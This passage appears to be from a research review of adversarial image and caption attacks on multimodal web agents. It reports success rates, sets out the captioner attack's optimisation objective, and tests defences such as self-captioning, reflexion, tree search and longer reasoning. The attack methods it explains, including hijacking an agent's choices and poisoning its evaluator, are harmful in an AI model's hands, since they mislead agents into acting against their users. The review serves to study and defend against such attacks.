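In the agent tests, the trigger image took up less than 5% of the page and usually had text near it. The closest arrangements in the table had success rates of 22% and 33%, and GPT-4V's 21% is close to the lower figure. Wu and colleagues suggest that mobile apps may be more vulnerable because a picture can fill more of the screen. The same would apply when an agent opens a product's page and sees a larger photo.

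Nor can the user count on the text for protection. The seller writes the listing, and can leave the colour out of the title.

### How a page weakens the altered pixels

Resizing can weaken the encoder attack, but it can't be the main cause of the drop, because changing the display size of a photo shown by itself made almost no difference to GPT-4V's captions. The attack computes its changes on the photo alone. When the photo appears on a web page, the browser may shrink it to a thumbnail, and the model's software may shrink the whole screenshot again. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so broad patterns survive but fine ones largely cancel out. For example, if the attacker made one pixel 16 levels brighter and the next 12 levels darker, a single pixel that replaces both is only 2 levels brighter.

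The photo also makes up much less of the model's input in a full screenshot. One of the CLIP encoders used to make the images, ViT-L/14@336px, divides a picture 336 pixels wide into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A photo shown alone fills all of them. If the same encoder received a 2,048-pixel page shrunk to 336 pixels, a 128-pixel photo would be 21 pixels wide and cover the area of about two patches, and the patches it fell in would probably also include some of the surrounding page. A commercial model may process a large screenshot in several pieces and keep more detail, but most of its image vectors would still come from other parts of the page.

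An agent that processes a page in pieces can cut the photo in two. Experiments with M-Attack, the 2025 method that uses random crops, give some idea of how much of the photo has to stay together. Li and colleagues got weaker transfer when they made images using crops of only 10% to 40% of the picture, and much better transfer when they allowed crops of up to 90%. The attack evidently works better when it can match larger parts of the scene. But M-Attack enlarges its crops, whereas a web page shrinks the whole photo, so this training doesn't prepare an image to work as a thumbnail.

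The attack may make a model mistake a black phone for a white one when it is the only product shown, but the model may still choose a phone that really is white when the two appear side by side.

Resizing can also help an attacker who plans for it. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated textured pictures with hidden instructions that models could read only after the pictures were shrunk. Across four closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method worked in 59% of cases at 64 pixels, 18% at 128 and 6% at 336. In web agents, it produced the behaviour the attacker wanted only about 4% of the time. Because these pictures were made from scratch to hide text, the rates are weak evidence about slightly altered product photos.

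*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) found that even visible text and graphics added to an image misled models less when the additions were smaller or more transparent. The effect fell most steeply for graphics without text.

### Image size and layout in newer tests

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of image size directly in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. Their attacker is far more powerful than the seller in the 2024 study, with full access to an open model and to the agent's code, and computes the changes on pictures of the whole page. The test page had four candidates of equal size, one altered within a budget of 16/255. They made a separate altered image for each size and counted how often the browser carried out the attacker's click.

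| Share of the screenshot | Average success | Range over five open models |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.8% | 52.4–68.2% |
| 5% | 85.3% | 78.3–90.4% |
| 10% | 97.4% | 93.5–100% |

Even an attacker who prepares for the exact size succeeds about a third less often when the photo shrinks from 10% of the screen to 2%. The encoder attack does not include this preparation. The five models, which included LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, were fairly small and already old by 2026.

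The pattern was similar on real websites. On Care.com, where listings often have small thumbnails, attack success ranged from 69% to 80% depending on the model, compared with 87% to 98% on shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites. Han and colleagues point out that requests there often depend on attributes a photo does not show, such as a babysitter's experience, so image size is only part of the explanation.

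They also varied what surrounded the photo. With four candidates on a shopping page, success fell from 97.4% when one neighbour was new to 91.4% when all three were. Moving the photo to other positions lowered success from 96.8% to 85.6%, and it was 80.0% when both position and neighbours changed. The attack still succeeded this often because the search had already included many page arrangements.

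An image made on one fixed screenshot did far worse. Han and colleagues adapted the 2024 study's approach so that the altered photo steered the model's written reasoning, and computed the changes on a single page. The attack succeeded 8% to 20% of the time on the arrangement used to make the image and at most 5.5% of the time on new ones. It requires full access to the model, so these results don't test the encoder attack, which is computed without a page and so can't become tied to one.

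Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, ran the encoder attack on newer models. Their agent, which used one of four open models (Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL or EvoCUA), chose among five products in a shop. It chose the attacker's product 19.7% of the time with the altered photo and 20.7% with the original, so the attack had no effect.

Without the comparison, 19.7% would look similar to the 2024 success rates, but the 2024 attacks were less likely to succeed by chance because the user's request normally ruled out the result the attacker wanted. Seip and Hein's test was also harder. They limited changes to 8/255, half the earlier budget, and tried to make a product generally more attractive to the agent, whereas the 2024 attack mostly changed one fact the user had asked about. Their result is good evidence that the old attack doesn't work as a general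 way to promote a product, but weaker evidence that it can no longer make the agent misread a single fact, such as a phone's color.

Seip and Hein developed their own attack, which draws a model's attention to the altered photo and requires access to that model's parameters. It succeeded 83.7% of the time in the shop but 50.5% on an accommodation site with eight listings and smaller photos, where agents chose the same listing 11.2% of the time when its photo was unaltered. The accommodation site also showed prices, ratings and room types, so the drop can't be attributed to photo size alone. Success rates also differed by model, with 89.4% on Qwen3-VL and 25.5% on GLM-4.6V.

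Attacks designed to work within a full page have so far transferred poorly to unrelated models. Han and colleagues found success rates of 4.5% to 23.8% across different model families. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), which used small trigger images in changing screenshots, likewise found that attacks transferred better between related models and that transfer collapsed between dissimilar ones. The success rate of Seip and Hein's attack was within a few percentage points of the rate for unaltered photos on two small commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite.

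An attacker facing a closed model therefore has two imperfect options. One is an image made on open encoders, which can transfer to the model but loses much of its effect on a page. The other is an image made for the page, which keeps its effect there but seldom works outside its own family of models. The tests of O-Attack and VISTA don't show how often their images would mislead a current commercial agent as thumbnails. Better vision could help the attacker as well as the agent, because a model that reads small pictures more accurately may also pick up more of the altered pixels. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the agents that completed more of their users' tasks also tended to fall for more of the attacks.

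## What changes when the agent uses a captioner?

Developers can add a captioner to compensate for an agent's poor reading of thumbnails. In the first version of Wu and colleagues' study, the GPT-4V agent completed 82% of its users' tasks with captions from LLaVA and 60% without captions. But the captions also made a seller's attack with one altered photo much more effective.

Adding captions to Koh and colleagues' text-only GPT-4 agent raised its success rate more than then switching to GPT-4V and adding the screenshot, which raised it by another 2.3 percentage points. Captions helped weaker models less. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 2.20% to 2.97%, and LLaMA-2-70B's fell slightly. GPT-3.5 did about as well with captions from LLaVA (2.75%) as with those from BLIP-2 (2.97%), so Koh and colleagues used BLIP-2, the smaller model.

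So a developer has little reason to pay for a commercial captioning model when a free one will do. Wu and colleagues add that this kind of preprocessing often runs on the user's side rather than on a company's servers, which makes developers likely to choose an open model. If they do, an attacker can download the same model.

### Making the captioner write a chosen sentence

A captioner writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image and the tokens it has already written. In the captioner attack, the attacker chooses a target sentence *z* and searches for the change δ to the photo *x* that makes the captioner, π, most likely to write it:

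max log π(*z* | *x* + δ),  subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/256,

where log π(*z* | *x* + δ) = Σₜ log π(*z*ₜ | *x* + δ, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁).

In the second line, the log-probability of the sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The perturbation budget is the same as in the encoder attack.

Suppose the target is "a white cellphone", the photo shows a black one, and each word is one token. The captioner might give the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.8 (invented numbers). Their product is 0.0072, and its natural logarithm is −4.9. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from "white", so the attacker gains most by raising that word's probability. If the altered pixels raise it to 0.9 and leave the other two unchanged, the product becomes 0.648 and its logarithm −0.4.

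Wu and colleagues searched in small steps using projected gradient descent, a standard method. If the captioner always writes its most probable next token, the attacker only has to make each token of the target sentence more probable than the alternatives at its position. The sentence as a whole doesn't need to be highly probable.

This makes long and strange captions possible. Some of Wu and colleagues' target captions were plain descriptions, such as a blue dirt bike parked in the grass. Others added a false price, mileage or seller's name to an ordinary description, and the longest were several sentences of emphatic instructions. Wu and colleagues list twelve examples, and LLaVA wrote eleven of them word for word. The encoder attack can't do this because it only makes a photo resemble a short description. No change to a photo of a jet ski makes it resemble a lower price.

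The false caption reaches the commercial model as ordinary text, so the adversarial image doesn't have to transfer to that model. But the attacker has to know or guess which captioner the agent uses, since an image made for LLaVA may have little effect on BLIP-2.

### Success with false facts and with new instructions

In the first version of the study, the captioner attack achieved 75% of the illusioning goals and 57% of the misdirection goals on the GPT-4V agent. It achieved 48% and 11%, respectively, on the GPT-4o agent.

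Attacks that gave the agent new instructions (misdirection) succeeded about four-fifths less often against GPT-4o than against GPT-4V, but attacks that fed it false facts (illusioning) succeeded only about a third less often. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which commands from the developer and the user outrank any in a web page. The pattern fits that guess, because such training teaches a model to ignore a command in a web page to post a comment, but gives it no obvious reason to doubt a statement there that a phone is white.

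The wording of the attacks may also have made GPT-4o look more robust than it is. Wu and colleagues chose the texts that worked best against GPT-4V, and texts tuned to GPT-4o might have succeeded more often.

The version published in 2025 combines both kinds of goal and reports that the attack succeeded on 31% of tasks with GPT-4o. If about 111 of the 200 tasks were illusioning tasks, that is roughly 53 successes with false facts and 10 with new instructions. When the attacker could write directly into the listing, the success rate with GPT-4o was 40%, so altering only a photo was about three-quarters as effective as inserting text openly.

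### Text against pixels

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4V caption the same images to see whether the altered pixels had also misled it. It described 95% of them accurately, yet the agent built on it usually acted on LLaVA's false caption.

This suggests that GPT-4V gives text more weight than images, but the two tests weren't quite alike. GPT-4V wrote its accurate captions from the full-size photo, whereas the agent received a thumbnail on a crowded page. In a test of single steps rather than whole tasks, the agent chose the right action only 65% of the time without captions, so its view of the thumbnail was often poor, and relying on a clear caption may have been sensible. Many of the false captions also concerned prices, mileages or sellers' names, which a photo can't contradict, so the agent had to weigh those captions against other text on the page rather than against the image.

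Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, studied this kind of conflict outside agents. They asked ten models questions about images and added a passage that supported a wrong answer. They then took the questions on which a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone, and counted how often it kept each answer when it received both. If *p*_text and *p*_image are those shares, the text preference ratio is

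*p*_text / (*p*_text + *p*_image).

On everyday photos, the ratio with false text was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 83% for Claude Haiku, 52% for GPT-4o mini, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. The larger commercial models usually followed the image, although GPT-4o acted on false captions in nearly half of the illusioning tasks in Wu and colleagues' study. But Deng and colleagues' models had an easier task, because they had only one image to examine and the prompt warned them that the text might be wrong.

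The ratio also varied widely for the same model. For GPT-4o it was 49% on mathematical problems with figures, but only 0.8% on identifying a website's brand from a screenshot and HTML containing a false brand name. A logo is easier to recognise than a geometric diagram is to interpret. Deng and colleagues found that when a model was confident in its answer from one source, text or image, and unsure of its answer from the other, it tended to follow the source it was confident in. Telling a model which source to focus on had little effect. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the average ratio was 16.8% when the prompt said to focus on the text and 14.2% when it said to focus on the image.

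Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned this observation into a formula. A model has to choose between the answer that the text supports and the answer that the image supports. Its preference, *s*, is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the text's answer, so a positive value means that the text wins. They predict it as

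*s* = β_T *e*_T + β_V *e*_V + π₀.

Here *e*_T is how far the text alone shifts the model towards the text's answer, and *e*_V is how far the image alone shifts it towards that same answer, which is usually negative. β_T and β_V are the weights the model gives to the text and the image, and π₀ is its preference before it receives either.

Suppose a caption falsely describes a black phone as white. With invented numbers, let *e*_T be 3, π₀ be 0, and the weights be 0.7 for text and 1.1 for images, so the model gives images more weight. If a large photo gives *e*_V = −4, then *s* = 2.1 − 4.4 = −2.3, and the probability that the model answers "white" is about 9%. If a thumbnail gives *e*_V = −1, then *s* = 2.1 − 1.1 = 1.0, and the probability is about 73%. The weights are the same in both cases, but the model is likely to follow the caption only when the image is hard to read.

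Barua and colleagues tested the formula on 2,765 conflicts with four open models, blurring images and replacing words in texts. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted cases where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preference for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. It did much better than a rule that follows the more confident source.

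On clean inputs, the text supplied on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image. Barua and colleagues expected this because the text states an answer, while the model has to work out what the image shows. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave more weight to images in every test, yet Qwen3.5 still leaned towards the text on photos of real-world scenes. An agent can therefore act on a false caption even if it has no general bias towards text. The models were small and weren't operating websites, so the formula is only a plausible explanation of GPT-4V's behaviour.

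Some models instead favor the image over the caption. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, asked models to report what a caption said when the image showed something else. Many, including InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, could not report the caption faithfully because the image interfered.

*VisualMontage* (2026) describes an attack that misleads agents with sequences of authentic images. Against GPT-5.6-luna, a newer commercial model, captions written for the attack raised the success rate by only 2.63 percentage points compared with neutral descriptions. But the attackers had already chosen and arranged the images to mislead, so the captions could add less to the deception than a false caption beside an ordinary-looking product photo.

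### When the agent captions its own images

Since GPT-4V described the altered photos accurately, an obvious remedy is to have it write the captions too. In self-captioning, the agent's software sends each image on the page to GPT-4V separately, then gives the descriptions back to GPT-4V when it has to choose an action. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the captioner attack's success rate to 5–6%.

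The result also suggests that the attack works mainly through the captions. Only the captions changed, while the photos and the policy model stayed the same. If the altered pixels had misled GPT-4V directly, many of the attacks should have survived. The test isn't a perfect control, though, because the agent received a true caption in place of the false one, and the true caption could correct a mistaken reading of the screenshot.

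An attacker who knows that the agent captions its own images can switch to the encoder attack. This attack succeeded on 21% of illusioning goals against the GPT-4V agent without captions and 43% against the self-captioning agent. The table lists the better image attack against each type of agent, with illusioning rates from the first version of the study.

| Source of captions | Attack | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
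|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Captioner attack | 75% | 48% |
| The agent's own model | Encoder attack | 43% | 34% |
| None | Encoder attack | 21% | 18% |

An agent that captions images one at a time loses much of the protection that a full page provides. The attacker computes the change on the photo alone, and the self-captioning agent also gives the commercial model the photo alone, without surrounding page content that could conflict with it. In this setting, 71% of GPT-4V's captions matched the target for visual attributes.

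The false caption then goes into the prompt as plain text. A model that might have misread the thumbnail only occasionally now also receives a written claim that the phone is white. The altered photo is still in the screenshot, where it may support the claim or at least be too small to refute it. In Barua and colleagues' terms, the attack has created strong text evidence and weakened the image evidence against it.

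The best image attack still succeeded less often against self-captioning than against an open captioner. But self-captioning required many more calls to the commercial model, because 70% of the pages in Wu and colleagues' tests had more than ten images.

### Tracing the false caption through the agent

Final success rates don't show where an attack failed. The captioner may not have written the false sentence, or the policy model may have ignored it. In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues separate these possibilities by representing the agent as a graph. The nodes are the agent's components, the website, and the end of the task. An edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output is an input to the second. One edge carries captions from the captioner to the policy model, and another carries actions from the policy model.

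Each edge *e* has a weight λ(*e*) between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the attack gets that far. To define it, Wu and colleagues first give a score to each output *c* that passes along the edge. The score, AdvIn(*c*), is the highest attack success rate that *c* could cause if the attacker tampered with nothing further along. In their test websites, the same action always has the same result, so the score is either 1 or 0. A caption scores 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal. The edge's weight is the average score over all runs:

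λ(*e*) = E[AdvIn(*c*)], with *c* drawn from the outputs that pass along *e*.

In Wu and colleagues' example, 80% of captions contain an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal, so the edge from the captioner has a weight of 0.8. The policy model follows half of those instructions. As a result, 40% of runs produce an action that serves the attacker, and the edge that carries actions has a weight of 0.4. The first weight includes the captions that this policy model ignores, since another model might follow them all. Researchers can therefore measure the captioner once and reuse the result when they replace the policy model.

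When GPT-4o used LLaVA's captions, the weight was 0.92 after the captioner and 0.31 after the policy model. The open captioner stopped almost no attacks, and GPT-4o stopped about two-thirds of those that reached it. When GPT-4o captioned the images itself and faced the encoder attack, the weights were 0.38 and 0.19. Most attacks failed at the captioning step, and GPT-4o stopped half of the rest when it chose an action.

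GPT-4o acted on half of its own false captions but only a third of LLaVA's, probably because LLaVA's included many instructions, which GPT-4o rarely followed. A rough calculation for the illusioning tasks alone removes most of the difference. If LLaVA's captions were false in 92% of those tasks too, the attack's 48% success rate means GPT-4o acted on 48/92, or 52%, of them. For self-captioning, suppose the encoder attack produced false captions only in illusioning tasks, which were about 56% of the total. The 38% rate of false captions across all tasks then becomes 0.38/0.56, or 68%, of illusioning tasks, and the attack's 34% success rate is half of that. On these assumptions, a false description led GPT-4o to the attacker's goal about half of the time, whichever model wrote it.

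The same calculation for GPT-4V with LLaVA's captions gives 75/92, or 82%, the same as its success rate on ordinary tasks with captions. GPT-4V seems to have acted on false captions about as readily as on true ones.

These ratios are only approximate because the policy model receives the screenshot as well as the captions. Some successes of the encoder attack on self-captioning agents may have come from the altered thumbnail, even where the caption was accurate. The published weights also combine very different kinds of tasks. They are most useful for comparing designs, and here they show that adding a captioner made the agent more vulnerable. An image attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 10% of all tasks without captions and in 31% with LLaVA's captions.

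### Captioners in newer agents

Descriptions of more recent agents seldom include a separate captioner. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes web agents as reading a page's underlying code, analysing screenshots with tools such as text recognition, or doing both. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes designs that combine screenshots with the accessibility tree. The agent in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) receives an accessibility tree and a numbered screenshot, like Koh and colleagues' agent, but its instructions don't mention generated captions. Developers probably need a separate captioner less now that policy models are better at reading images.

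If so, the captioner attack's 75% and 48% success rates apply to a design that has become less common. But published research designs don't show whether commercial agents use captions internally. Captions could also come from outside the agent. If a marketplace used an open model to write alt text for its sellers' photos, an altered photo could produce a false description that reached every agent reading the page's text. Stored captions are another possible route. In the data that *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) uses to attack agents' long-term memory, each image is stored with a text caption.

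Even without captions, an agent that receives both a screenshot and a page's structure can find that they disagree. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tests this with 735 examples from websites, phones and desktop programs. In one, the screenshot shows a button labelled "Reservations", while the page's structure names it "Budget Truck". Of the examples, 225 come from live websites that nobody had tampered with. Some of these mismatches arise because a clock, counter or price ticker changes between the software saving the page's text and taking the screenshot. An agent that stopped at every disagreement between text and image would therefore also stop on ordinary pages.

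## Do reflection and search protect the agent?

In the simplest agents, the policy model proposes an action and the software carries it out. Other agents check their work or compare several options before settling on a result, and this second judgement usually helps them complete more of their users' tasks. It might also let an agent notice that it has picked a black phone for a user who wanted a white one. Wu and colleagues tested two of these designs, reflexion and tree search. Both lowered the attacker's success rate when the component making the second judgement received accurate captions, and raised it when that component received false ones.

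In these experiments GPT-4o was the policy model, LLaVA wrote the captions, and the attacker used the captioner attack. Without reflexion or tree search, this agent achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks.

### A second attempt

In a reflexion agent, the policy model first attempts the whole task. An evaluator then reviews the full record of the attempt and decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal. If the evaluator accepts the attempt, the task ends. Otherwise, it writes a reflection, a note on what went wrong, and the policy model tries again with that note in its prompt. Wu and colleagues allowed at most two attempts.

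They first gave the policy model false captions and the evaluator accurate ones. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 25%. In numbers of tasks, out of 200, the sum works as follows:

- The first attempt achieves the attacker's goal in 62 tasks (31%).
- The evaluator accepts 36 of these attempts (18% of all tasks) and rejects the other 26.
- Second attempts achieve the attacker's goal in 14 tasks (7%).
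- The total is 36 + 14 = 50 tasks, or 25%.

None of the evaluator's reflections pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. But the policy model still had the false caption in its prompt when it tried again, which probably explains most of the 14 failures on the second attempt.

More surprisingly, an evaluator with accurate captions accepted 36 of the 62 hijacked attempts. One likely reason is that it checks only whether the user got what they asked for. If the agent posts a favourable comment on the seller's product and then puts the right headphones in the cart, it has met the user's goal and can pass the evaluation.

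The 25% rate also holds only if rejecting an attempt cancels its effects. A second attempt can replace a wrong answer to a question, but if the first attempt posted a comment or placed an order on a real marketplace, the comment or order is still there when the agent starts again. If every first attempt that served the attacker counted, the rate would be at least 31%, so this evaluator would offer no protection when actions can't be undone.

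Wu and colleagues then gave false captions to both the policy model and the evaluator, and the attack success rate rose to 36%. The evaluator accepted hijacked first attempts in 21% of tasks, so the other 15 percentage points must have come from second attempts, which was about twice their contribution before. False reflections can explain only part of that, because the evaluator wrote them in just 6% of tasks. The evaluator also rejected more attempts that had not served the attacker, and each rejection gave the policy model another chance to act on the false caption.

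Finally, they gave the policy model accurate captions and attacked only the evaluator. The agent achieved the attacker's goal in 8% of tasks. The evaluator rejected some good attempts and wrote reflections that served the attacker in 9% of tasks, and the policy model seems to have followed most of them. Some of the 8% may be accidental, since an agent can occasionally pick the seller's product without any attack.

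### A choice between several actions

A tree search agent makes its second judgement at every step. The policy model proposes several actions, a value function scores each on how well it serves the user's goal, and the search algorithm uses the scores to pick one. Wu and colleagues used a version that considers three actions and looks one step ahead.

Suppose a user wants a white phone, and the policy model proposes opening a listing for a white phone, opening the seller's listing for a black one, or scrolling down. With accurate captions, the value function might score these actions at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 (invented numbers), so the agent opens the white phone's listing. If a false caption describes the black phone as white and as the cheapest on the page, the score for opening the seller's listing might rise to 0.9. The agent would then open that listing, even if the policy model had given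 that action a lower probability than opening the white phone's listing.

The results were close to those for reflexion. The changes below are relative to the base agent's 31%.

| Components that received false captions | Reflexion | Change | Tree search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 25% | −19% | 26% | −16% |
| Policy model and evaluator or value function | 36% | +16% | 38% | +23% |
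| Evaluator or value function only | 8% | | 8% | |

Wu and colleagues' own percentages differ slightly from these. For example, they give an increase of 15% for the attacked evaluator in one place and 20% in another.

Tree search added another weakness. A policy model with accurate captions rarely prefers the action the attacker wants, but it may include that action when it has to suggest three different ones. An attacked value function can then select it. Wu and colleagues conclude that exploring more makes an agent easier to exploit.

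Each change from the base agent is only 10 to 14 tasks out of 200, so chance may explain part of it. The difference between giving the evaluator or value function accurate captions and giving it false ones is larger, at 22 tasks for reflexion and 24 for tree search. This is better evidence that the protection depends on what that component receives.

### When the checker receives the same false caption

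Wu and colleagues simulated an attack on the evaluator or the value function by giving it a caption from the attacked captioner. Otherwise, they gave it an accurate caption. They did not compute separate images to fool either component. The experiments therefore measure the damage once a false caption has reached a component. They don't test whether the encoder attack, which relies on transfer to a commercial model's own vision, would fool an evaluator that examines the screenshot directly.

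The rates of 36% and 38% are probably more realistic for an agent with one open captioner. The simplest way to build such an agent is to caption each image once and pass that caption to every component, so the seller would attack both the policy model and the evaluator or value function with the same photo. To get the lower rates, a developer would have to give the evaluator or value function its information from a source other than the shared caption.

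Withholding the seller's content from the evaluator would not work for many tasks. If the user asked for a green polo shirt and only the photo shows the colour, the evaluator needs the photo too. The evaluator could use a different captioner, and an image made to mislead LLaVA might well fail against it. An attacker who knew both captioners could try to compute a single image that misleads both, much as the encoder attack does with four CLIP models. If the evaluator and the policy model both run on GPT-4o and receive the same picture, they may make the same mistake.

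### Reasoning before an answer

A model can also check itself within a single step by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The agents in the 2024 study did this before every action, so the attack success rates against them already reflect any protection it gave.

Early tests with altered images used small open models. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them, MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. The researchers had full access to the models and could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. The models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes and school science. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly with reasoning when given the unaltered image.

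The first attack altered images to make the model choose a wrong answer. LLaVA then answered 0.7% of questions about everyday scenes correctly without reasoning and 36% with it. On science questions, the figures were 1.1% and 57%. Reasoning helped the other models less. OpenFlamingo, for example, went from 3.5% to 11% on everyday scenes. The choice of questions also favoured reasoning, since OpenFlamingo could answer only 35% of those questions without it even with unaltered images.

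Wang and colleagues call the benefit of reasoning first marginal. That seems too harsh for LLaVA, but the benefit was easy to remove. They computed a new change to the image that made the model skip the reasoning its prompt asked for and immediately give a wrong answer. LLaVA's accuracy fell to 12% on everyday scenes and 22% on science questions.

The first attack targeted only the letter of the final answer, but when it succeeded, the models' written reasoning also changed in 84% of cases for OpenFlamingo, 98% for LLaVA and 100% for MiniGPT4. In one case, the description changed from a panda with black patches round its eyes to a monkey with sunglasses. This suggests that reasoning gave some protection because the altered pixels usually had to change the description as well as the answer, which is harder than changing one letter. Once the description had changed, the model's reasoning supported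 the false answer.

Text can cut reasoning short too. Two of the false captions that Wu and colleagues list include an instruction not to reason step by step, and LLaVA produced one of them word for word. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that a similar text attack made OpenAI's o1-mini reason less and err more often, while o1-preview resisted it much better. They suggest that a monitor could flag answers with unusually little reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that a simple check like this raised many false alarms, because easy images need little reasoning.

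### More time to reason

Models trained to reason at length can spend thousands of tokens on a question before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much computation the o1 models used to reason. In one test, a model had to answer a factual question from a web page in which the researchers had planted instructions to output a particular word. As the models reasoned longer, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

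Altered images were harder to overcome. Zaremba and colleagues used 200 images that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues had made to mislead Google's Bard, with changes of up to 16/255. They asked a version of o1 that accepts images to choose the right label for each picture, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. More reasoning made the model more accurate, but the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, as McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. Some of the remaining errors would have happened without an attack, although McDonald and colleagues note that the model did far better on the original pictures.

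The two tests plausibly differ because a planted instruction is still readable, so a model can use reasoning to detect that it did not come from the user, whereas an altered photo may leave the model with a false description and no sign that it is false. Even with text, longer reasoning doesn't always help much. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a set of 2,679 text attacks succeeded 35% of the time against Kimi K2 without thinking and 30% against the version with thinking.

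McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can still represent the altered image reasonably well. They tested this on Dong and colleagues' images with several open models, including two versions of LLaVA that had adversarial training, meaning training on altered images. FARE's developers retrained its image encoder this way, while Delta2 had adversarial training throughout. The table shows how often each model picked the right label without and with reasoning.

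| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

The three smaller models chose from 30 labels and the two large ones from 1,000, so the two groups' accuracies aren't directly comparable. For FARE and Delta2, reasoning added about as much accuracy on altered images as on the originals. For the models without adversarial training, it added about half as much or less on altered images as on the originals.

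McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the adversarially trained models gained significantly on altered images, but this depends on their strict significance threshold of 0.01. At the more usual 0.05, the gains of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen would also be significant. FARE gained only slightly more correct answers out of 200 than LLaVA-1.5 did (19 versus 13). The table is good evidence that reasoning helps ordinary models less when an image has been altered, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help them at all.

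McDonald and colleagues got a similar result with InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. They made it reason for a fixed number of tokens, up to several thousand, and repeated each test 30 times. Longer reasoning significantly improved its accuracy on altered images only after they had retrained its image encoder to withstand such changes. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the retrained model noted the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned the snout four times, wrote that there wasn't one, and chose the wrong label.

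### Reasoning from a false description

Another experiment by McDonald and colleagues closely resembles an agent with an attacked captioner. LLaVA-1.5, FARE and Delta2 described the altered images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose a label based only on the descriptions. Claude used either little reasoning or up to 16,000 tokens of it.

Extra reasoning did not improve Claude's answers when it worked from LLaVA's descriptions. LLaVA described one altered photo of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. FARE described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. Delta2 described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank" with little reasoning and the correct "American coot" with more. Extra reasoning helped Claude identify the bird from a vague but true description,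 but not from a description of a swimmer.

An agent's policy model usually has the screenshot as well as the caption, so it could in principle notice that the two conflict. But *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) notes earlier findings that long chains of thought can make vision-language models rely more on text and attend less to the image. If this holds for agents, more reasoning could make a false caption more influential. The same study found that reasoning models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B became less certain of their answers when prevented from reasoning. Greater certainty after reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has perceived the image correctly.

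Commercial models that examine the altered image themselves have gained little from reasoning either. Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on three pairs of related models and measured how often each described the attacker's target image instead of the real one.

| Standard model | Attack success | Reasoning model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | o1 | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 35% |
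| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% |

With 100 images per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the models in each pair share similar vision components and that the reasoning happens only in text. If so, both models would reason from the same misreading of the image.

The reasoning models may even have described the attacker's target image more completely. Li and colleagues listed keywords for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". The share of descriptions that matched every keyword was 20% for o1 and 13% for GPT-4o, 17% and 11% for the Gemini models, and 6% and 3% for the Claude models. But longer descriptions are more likely to match a keyword, so these results don't prove that reasoning made the models perceive the false scene more clearly.

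In 2026, Nie and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. At high effort, O-Attack succeeded slightly more often on GPT-5.5, and the average similarity between that model's descriptions of the altered and target images rose from 0.601 to 0.649. This is a modest change in one model, and the slight fall in attack success that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is in the opposite direction. Neither result suggests that today's models can reliably correct a false perception by reasoning.

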